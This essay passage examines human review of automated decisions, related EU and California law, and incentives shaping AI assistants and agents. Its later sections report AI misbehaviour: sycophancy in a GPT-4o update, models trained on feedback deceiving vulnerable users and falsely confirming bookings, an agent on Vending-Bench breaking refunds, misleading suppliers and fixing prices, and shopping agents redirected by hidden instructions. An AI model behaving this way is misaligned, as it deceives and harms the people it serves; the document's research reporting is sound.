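*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which researchers looked for signs that specialists had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. This is some evidence against wholesale copying, but the analysis compared notes in general, so it doesn't measure how often doctors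 would have caught a wrong assessment.

### Do people and AI decide better together?

A company deciding whether to add a human reviewer needs to know whether the reviewer and the software together do better than the software alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. It did better than people alone, so AI usually improved people's performance, though adding a person often made the results worse than the AI's alone.

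Whether people and an AI do better together than either does alone depends on which is more accurate to start with. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. People who know more than the AI can probably tell more easily when to ignore it.

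Combinations of people and algorithms generally lost accuracy in decision tasks and did relatively better in creative tasks, such as writing a text. This weakens the case for human review, because a loan officer who confirms or rejects a recommendation is making a decision. However, average accuracy in an experiment is a poor measure of how well review prevents rare disasters. A headphone shop might keep a manager who makes its ordinary prices slightly worse if she also stops the software from charging $7 instead of $70.

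### When a reviewer legitimises a bad system

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that requiring a human reviewer can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies with this kind of requirement and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because a person is nominally in charge. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of on the officials who bought the system.

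Green wants to reverse the burden of proof by requiring government agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, before they adopt one. The public would then review the plan. The same problem arises when a company defends its software by pointing to the employee who approves each decision, though Green's argument concerns only governments.

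Defenders of review reply that it works when reviewers have enough time, the authority to change the decision, and information that doesn't come from the software. Reviewers often lack at least one of these. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to the investors suing Zillow, the company's analysts had time and information but couldn't change the final offer.

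Giving people more time doesn't always reduce over-reliance. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that some earlier experiments found more reliance on automation under time pressure and others found less. Explanations don't reliably help either. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. A shop manager can check the explanation "A rival now charges $80" in a minute, but has no easy way to check "The demand index rose to 0.73."

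Making people decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that this and similar methods reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people liked them less. Deciding first also takes longer, so a company may need to reserve it for important decisions.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends varying the review according to the stakes. A hotel group could require a manager's approval for any rate above $400, alert staff to unusual changes below that amount, and review overall results every month. The monthly review covers every booking with little work but may detect harm to an individual guest too late.

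Reviewers' behaviour can also change over time. The same text cites Megan Stevenson's research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and then drifted back towards their old habits. This drift is the opposite of automation bias, and a test lasting a few weeks would have missed it. The conditions for good review are plausible, but Green's demand for evidence still applies, because an organisation can meet them all on paper without catching more mistakes.

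### What the law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

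The word "solely" creates a loophole, because a company might escape the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the applicant a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a score and that the bank had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

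The judgment matters for any supplier whose clients nearly always follow its scores. But the court gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

The EU may now make automation easier. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council, which represents the member states, had removed that change. A June draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) keeps Article 22 as a right. It adds that a company can treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, which would help a lender that wants to automate. People would still have the right to human intervention and to contest the decision.

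The Council agreed its position on this package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* later reported that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its position. The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions agree.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make it possible for overseers to understand a system's limits, override its output and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. High-risk uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants and pricing life and health insurance, but not setting ordinary shop prices. Companies that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Awareness alone is a weak remedy,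 and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many mistakes the overseers catch.

According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave final approval on 29 June 2026 to changes that postpone these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring. For AI in products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

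From 1 January 2027, California will require businesses that automate significant decisions about consumers to notify them and let them opt out, with some exceptions, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, jobs and healthcare, among others. They also let people ask how the technology was used in their case.

A business avoids these duties if a person is sufficiently involved. Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists the conditions: the reviewer must be able to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These include two of the conditions that defenders of review insist on, but set no minimum time. National Law Review points out that companies can use human involvement to avoid burdensome compliance work. This gives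 them a reason to appoint a reviewer even if the reviewer doesn't improve anything.

### Letting customers contest and outsiders audit

A right to contest automated decisions helps when an organisation has stopped checking them or when its staff can't overrule them. The person affected has a strong reason to look for a mistake and often knows facts that the software lacks.

Appeals are limited as a safeguard because few people use them. In the UnitedHealth case, the alleged rates are that 0.2% of patients appeal and 90% of appeals succeed. If those rates held at an insurer where 10% of refusals are wrong, appeals would correct only about 1.8% of its mistakes (90% × 0.2% ÷ 10%).

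People also need to know what to contest. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that someone refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system had used their data. That helps people who know about a decision, but a hotel guest who pays more because of a ranking has no decision to appeal. An insurer could reach more people by reviewing a random sample of refusals again without waiting for appeals, and reopening similar cases when it finds a mistake.

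Outside audits can help when an organisation has lost the ability to check its software's decisions, even if everyone inside trusts the software. The study of the American hospital's cost score helped in this way. The auditor needs access to the right data, and someone with power over the system has to act on the findings.

Publishing audit results may pressure companies to improve their software. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested three companies whose software for guessing a person's sex from a photograph had done badly in an earlier public audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The contrast is encouraging, although the companies were not chosen at random and those named in the first audit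 may have been about to improve anyway.

A legal duty to audit can achieve much less. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to publish independent bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. The missing audits don't prove that the others broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. As in California, a company can avoid scrutiny by pointing to a human decision-maker.

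### Planting errors and working without the software

Organizations can address automation bias by testing reviewers with deliberately planted errors, as mentioned in the previous section. If a bank plants 50 wrong recommendations and its loan officers catch 80% of such errors on average, chance could move the result by about 11 percentage points either way. A test this small can therefore identify a reviewer who approves everything, but it can't reliably show which of two good reviewers is better.

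Planted errors may also keep people alert, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to find tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rayed luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airport security systems add images of weapons to X-rays of real bags partly for this reason. The problem gets worse as software improves, because its mistakes become rarer.

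In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial plant with software that diagnosed faults, and let some of them see it fail during training. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. The sample was small and the work artificial, but the result suggests that letting staff see the software make a mistake may reduce over-reliance more than telling them about automation bias.

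Regular manual work, Bainbridge's remedy, addresses deskilling, and the best evidence comes from pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports on 16 airline pilots who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation removed. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing failed instruments, and those whose attention had wandered while supervising the automation tended to do worse.

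If pricing is similar, a hotel manager who enters rates by hand once a month by copying last year's is practising the wrong skill. She needs to estimate demand, choose the rates and compare her results with the software's. This may cost the hotel some profit, but it provides evidence about whether the software is still better, which the hotel can't get if the software sets every rate.

### Testing how to cope without a supplier

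Fallback plans protect an organisation when its software stops working, and exit plans let it stop using that software permanently. Both address lock-in, but they don't help people notice wrong decisions.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to manage their dependence on technology suppliers. A firm must test its continuity plans at least once a year. For services that support critical or important functions, it also needs a sufficiently tested exit plan that identifies alternatives and a way to move its data. The contract for such a service must include a transition period during which the old supplier keeps it running.

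DORA also requires firms to consider how hard a supplier is to replace and whether they depend too heavily on a few suppliers. A plan to switch suppliers that works for one bank may fail when every bank needs to switch at once. If 20 lenders name the same alternative supplier, and it can take on two new clients a month, the last lenders wait ten months.

Leaving a supplier's system can be risky even after years of preparation. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved 5.2 million customers from the system of its former owner, Lloyds, to a new one. Many customers lost access to their accounts, and service didn't return to normal until December. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million, partly for failures in managing the supplier of the new system. The case supports testing an exit in stages. It doesn't show that firms with tested exit plans do better, and no published trial seems to have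 compared them with firms without plans.

The EU's Data Act makes it cheaper for businesses of every kind to leave a cloud supplier. Since September 2025, customers of cloud services, including much rented software, have had the right to switch with no more than two months' notice. The supplier must help them export their data and normally complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, it can't charge for switching.

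The hotel in the earlier example would pay $12,000 to leave its pricing supplier. If $2,000 of that is the supplier's switching charge, the ban on such charges would lower the supplier's maximum overcharge over two years from about $500 a month to about $417. The hotel would still pay the remaining $10,000 to retrain staff and connect new software. It can take its own data, but the supplier can keep trade secrets such as the pricing model it built.

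The Council's June draft would soften these rules. For contracts from 12 September 2025 or earlier, most of the switching duties would not apply to heavily customised services or to small and medium-sized suppliers. The limits on switching charges would remain. Fixed-term contracts could also include proportionate penalties for ending them early, as long as these don't obstruct switching. For the hotel, a large enough penalty could cancel out its savings from the ban on switching charges.

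### Trials that would show which safeguards work

A trial of human review should compare at least four arrangements: the software alone, people alone, people who see the software's recommendation first, and people who decide before seeing it. Researchers could randomly assign a bank's loan officers to the last three and run the software separately on the same applications. They would need cases with known outcomes, including some with deliberately wrong recommendations, and would stop those recommendations from reaching real customers.

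Overall accuracy can hide harm that the software causes. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a better measure, which counts how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the software's. Suppose an officer working alone is right in 80 of 100 cases. With the software's advice, he corrects 10 of his 20 mistakes but abandons 6 of his right answers. His accuracy rises to 84%, but the software has caused 6 new mistakes that a better arrangement might prevent.

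The trial would need many more people than most of the medical studies. Detecting an improvement from 50% to 60% in the share of planted errors that officers catch takes about 390 planted errors in each group, by the formula given earlier for comparing two feeds. If each officer reviews 20 planted errors and the correlation between one officer's decisions is 0.1, each group needs about 57 officers, compared with 20 if the decisions were independent. The trial should also last for months, because reviewers adapt. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) gives recommendations for designing such trials.

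Other safeguards need different tests.

| Safeguard | What researchers would assign at random | What they would measure |
|---|---|---|
| Right to contest | Whether people who are refused must appeal or automatically get a second review | Share of all wrong refusals corrected |
| Outside audits | Which companies receive a published audit first | Errors on a later test that the companies haven't seen |
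| Planted errors | Whether reviewers receive them regularly, with feedback | Share of natural errors caught |
| Manual work | How often staff decide without the software | Skill without it after a year |
| Fallback and exit plans | Which branches practise a switch-off | Losses and recovery time in a later unannounced one |

Researchers testing planted errors as a safeguard should measure whether staff catch natural errors, because staff may learn to recognise the planted ones. Researchers testing manual practice should count the profit lost during practice as a cost. Switching off the automated system without warning would be too dangerous in a hospital, but a hotel group could reasonably do it on a few quiet days.

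Funding for human review should also depend on how well it performs against these alternatives. If a lender spends $500,000 a year on officers who catch 10% of its software's mistakes, and automatic second reviews of a sample catch 30% for the same sum, it should move the money to those reviews, however the law defines human involvement. If officers who decide first catch most of the mistakes and wrongly change few good decisions, the case for requiring a human reviewer would be much stronger.

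## Do AI assistants and agents bring the same risks?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT writes answers instead of ranking posts, and an AI agent also acts on a person's behalf, for example by placing orders. Both run on language models, which companies adjust after initial training to produce responses that score well. The risks resemble those of feeds and pricing systems if the score measures approval or sales, or if customers can no longer do without the model.

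### How training on approval rewards flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company adjusts its models. The model writes responses, several signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A simplified version looks much like a feed's ranking score:

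reward = w(quality) × quality + w(approval) × approval

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.4 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when the weight on approval is above 1. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an assistant's tendency to agree with or praise users too much.

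In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Training for the update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI thought that several changes, including this signal, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

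Before launch, a few expert testers told OpenAI that the model felt slightly off, but the A/B tests looked good and no test measured sycophancy, so the company went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the old version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

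OpenAI corrected the mistake in days, while Facebook's test of its quality terms took two years to show a loss. That is a fair reason for optimism, but this flattery was obvious enough to notice over a weekend. A milder version could have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

### When a model learns whom to flatter

Training on user approval can also reward a model for treating some users worse than others. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs. In another, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see that it had.

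The models behaved almost entirely well at first. After a few rounds of training, the therapy chatbot encouraged drug use and the booking assistant falsely told users that their bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users likely to reward harmful encouragement. Among 1,000 users, encouraging everyone would please 20 people and displease 980. A model that can tell the two groups apart can please all 1,000, and training produced such a model. The chatbot gave sensible advice to most people and harmful advice to those whose background suggested they were easily led.

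Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to stop the harmful advice, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Filtering out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

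The experiment used only simulated users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Like Carroll's earlier simulation of feeds, the experiment shows that the incentive can produce this behaviour, but not how often it does so in real products. It also suggests that a company should check its AI's answers to vulnerable users separately, because a harm that affects 2% of people barely changes an average.

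### How sycophantic assistants were in 2026

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In a set of disputes from the online forum Reddit where members had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

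The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or criticised their actions. Those who got the endorsing version became about 25% more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers more highly and were about 13% more willing to use the chatbot again.

This weakens the argument from repeat business, because people wanted more of the advice that left them less willing to make up. But the comparison had no neutral chatbot, so part of the difference may come from people disliking criticism. Participants also stated their intentions immediately afterwards, and someone who loses a friend by following bad advice may think less of the chatbot a month later.

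In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested newer models through the consumer websites that most people use and through the programming interfaces (APIs) that developers use to build products. The table combines four measures, including softening deserved criticism and accepting a user's one-sided account.

| Assistant | Sycophantic through the API | Sycophantic on the consumer website |
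|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek | 68.3% | 60.5% |

Telling both people in a conflict that they were not at fault is hard to excuse as politeness, and one of the four measures counted how often models did this. The researchers described 1,000 conflicts from each side in turn. ChatGPT told both people they were not at fault 24 percentage points more often on its website than through the API. DeepSeek did so far less often on its website (43%, compared with 82% through the API).

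The study can't show why the websites differ. Companies may instruct their consumer products to be warmer, but they may also add other instructions and safety features. Some of the behaviour classed as sycophantic, such as acknowledging that someone feels hurt, can be appropriate. Still, a regulator that tested only the API would underestimate what most users of three of these products see.

Making assistants popular doesn't have to make them sycophantic. Klem and Peters cite a study by Kirgis and colleagues that rated overt flattery in long simulated conversations. On ChatGPT's website, the average rating fell from 1.66 with GPT-4o to 0.78 with its successor, GPT-5.

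### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers. It also said it would keep conversations private from advertisers and doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

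Anthropic, which makes Claude, took the opposite approach the same month. *Claude is a space to think* (2026) promised that advertisements would not appear beside conversations and that advertisers would not influence answers. The company argued that advertising would give it a reason to prolong conversations that should be short. It said it might change the policy, but would explain why if it did.

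Users would struggle to notice if a company broke such a promise. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot whose answers contained no advertisements, labelled advertisements or unlabelled advertisements. Participants had difficulty spotting the advertisements and rated the answers with unlabelled ones more highly. When they learned about the advertisements, they found them manipulative and intrusive.

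That experiment shows that satisfaction ratings are a poor check on whether answers are independent. It is not evidence about ChatGPT, because it put advertisements inside the answers, which OpenAI says it doesn't do.

Even if advertisers don't influence an assistant's answers, a company that shows advertisements beside conversations can still earn more when those conversations are longer or more frequent. Whether OpenAI acts on that incentive depends on how it trains its models and decides which to launch, and outsiders can't see either.

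### Do subscriptions remove the incentive?

The main argument that AI assistants will avoid the problems of feeds is that many customers pay for them. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and each message costs the company 1 cent to answer. The company makes $17 if she sends 300 messages and only $5 if she sends 1,500. It would rather she got a good answer quickly and closed the app, whereas a video app funded by advertising earns more if she keeps watching.

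But the company still wants her to renew. If 10% of subscribers like her cancel each month, they stay for 10 months on average, and each brings in $170 at 300 messages a month. If a more flattering model reduces cancellations to 8%, they stay for 12.5 months and each brings in $212.50. Under a subscription, the company earns nothing extra when she spends more minutes chatting, but it can still earn more by winning her approval. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study were more willing to return to the flattering chatbot, which suggests that this gain could be substantial.

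Klem and Peters' results don't support a simple link between advertising and sycophancy either. Claude, whose maker has promised to keep it free of advertising, was 18.4 percentage points more sycophantic on its website than through the API. The difference for ChatGPT was almost the same, at 18.0 points. This is weak evidence, because advertising in ChatGPT was new and the products differ in many other ways.

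The argument is stronger for business customers. A company that uses a model to check invoices can count the mistakes, and it gains nothing from the model's praise. But suppliers often charge developers by the amount of text a model processes, which gives the suppliers a reason to welcome longer answers.

### Agents told to make money

An agent can pursue profit directly if its owner tells it to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another language model simulated audiences choosing between competing versions, and training favoured the kind of text that won.

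The table gives the results El and Zou highlight. These are all relative increases, so they don't show how common the bad behaviour was to begin with.

| Task | Gain | Harmful side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation |

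Deceptive marketing here includes claiming features that the product description doesn't mention. It increased even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The audience couldn't check the claims, so an invented feature could win a sale as easily as a real one, although nobody had rewarded deception directly. Unlike the simulated audience, real customers can return a product and leave a bad review.

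Vending-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, gives an agent a longer job. In its second version, the agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles complaints, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,018, compared with about $5,478 for the previous leader, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

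Some of the methods would get a human manager into trouble. Claude promised a customer a refund and then didn't pay it, and it misled suppliers to get lower prices. In a version with competing machines, it arranged with its rivals to charge the same prices. This went further than the language-model sellers in an earlier section, which kept prices high without communicating.

The agent's instructions were to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its balance, and Andon Labs noted signs that the model had identified the test as a simulation. It might behave differently with real customers, or if instructed to obey the law. By contrast, an earlier Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025 let employees talk it into discounts, and it lost money. The two tests used different models and instructions, so they can't show which behaviour is more typical, but an agent that is polite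 in conversation won't necessarily be honest when it is scored on profit.

### How shopping agents choose

Buyers can use agents too. If an agent compares every offer and chooses well, it could protect people from the tricks that work on tired shoppers and make sellers compete harder.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents in a mock online shop, randomly varying products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. The agents responded sensibly to price and ratings. They were less likely to choose products labelled "sponsored" and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed. But a product's position on the page also affected their choices, and different models preferred different positions. Sellers could sometimes gain sales by rewriting a product's description to suit the agent.

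Microsoft researchers found a different weakness when they had customers' agents deal with businesses' agents in a simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better offer. Some models were also easy to manipulate, and businesses could redirect payments to themselves by hiding instructions in their messages, although one of the stronger models resisted these attacks.

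Both experiments tested models from 2025 in artificial markets, and newer models may no longer behave this way. Having many decision-makers share one algorithm would still be a concern. If millions of people use the same agent, a seller who finds its weakness can take sales from better products across the whole market.

The agent's supplier can also have its own interests. If it earns a 5% commission from one shop and nothing from another, it gains $5 by steering a $100 purchase to the first, even if the second charges $95. The customer is in much the same position as Kaye's hotel guests, who couldn't know that the ranking had raised their price.

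### Depending on a model supplier

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. A company that has gained little from its agents could presumably drop them without much loss. Dependence becomes more likely once a company builds its own product on someone else's model.

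Cursor, a tool that helps programmers write code, was built this way. It offered models from several suppliers and had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years. In August 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. OpenAI's contract let it cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. Two weeks after the purchase, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end Cursor's access on 12 November and would supply no new models in the meantime. It said it couldn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken them before.

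Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. But he added that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of user traffic. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Cursor was not very dependent on OpenAI, judged by whether it could replace a supplier.

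Cursor users could connect their own OpenAI accounts and pay for what they used, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) explains that this would not work for autocomplete, background agents or automations. Programmers who had built a routine around those features had more to lose than other users, and would have had 76 days to find a new routine.

The cutoff never happened; on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and to add its most advanced ones. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal strengthens protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output, and that neither company disclosed the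 financial terms.

*OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the reversal to technical progress by both teams. Clubic relays speculation by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI didn't want to give up a popular product while trying to raise revenue before selling shares to the public. If so, the profit motive protected users here. A small firm that relied on one supplier for 95% of its traffic would have much less bargaining power and would need a tested exit plan like those European banks must have.

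Suppliers can also change a model without withdrawing it. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached ChatGPT's users in two days, and most of them had no say in it. Central control also let OpenAI restore the old version for everyone in about 24 hours. A company that builds on a model can protect itself by keeping a few hundred questions with known good answers and rerunning them after every update. A second supplier helps if the first cuts off access, but it helps less with mistakes, since models from different companies often make the same ones.

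### What would show that the incentives differ

To test whether advertisements influence an assistant's answers, auditors could send the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertising. If the assistant normally recommends an advertiser's product 10% of the time, reliably detecting a rise to 12% would take about 3,800 answers from each kind of account. Auditors should use the consumer product, because the API may behave differently. The test would miss any influence that affected both kinds of account equally, so auditors should also compare recommendations before and after a company starts advertising.

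Testing the effect of subscriptions is harder, because a company may use the same model for everyone. It could randomly give some subscribers a more candid version for six months, then compare renewals and ask people how the advice had turned out. If the candid version kept at least as many subscribers, the need for renewals would favour honest advice, and optimists would be right that assistants differ from feeds. If it lost subscribers even though their decisions had turned out better, paying for an assistant would not be enough to protect users. The company's choice of which version to launch would then show how much revenue it was willing to give up for them.

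Researchers could repeat the profit-making tests of agents with real buyers, refunds and reviews, and with an instruction to deal honestly. If honest agents earned about as much as the others over a year, owners would have little reason to tolerate deception. If honest agents earned clearly less, owners who judged their agents by profit alone would tend to choose dishonest ones, even if no owner had asked for dishonesty.
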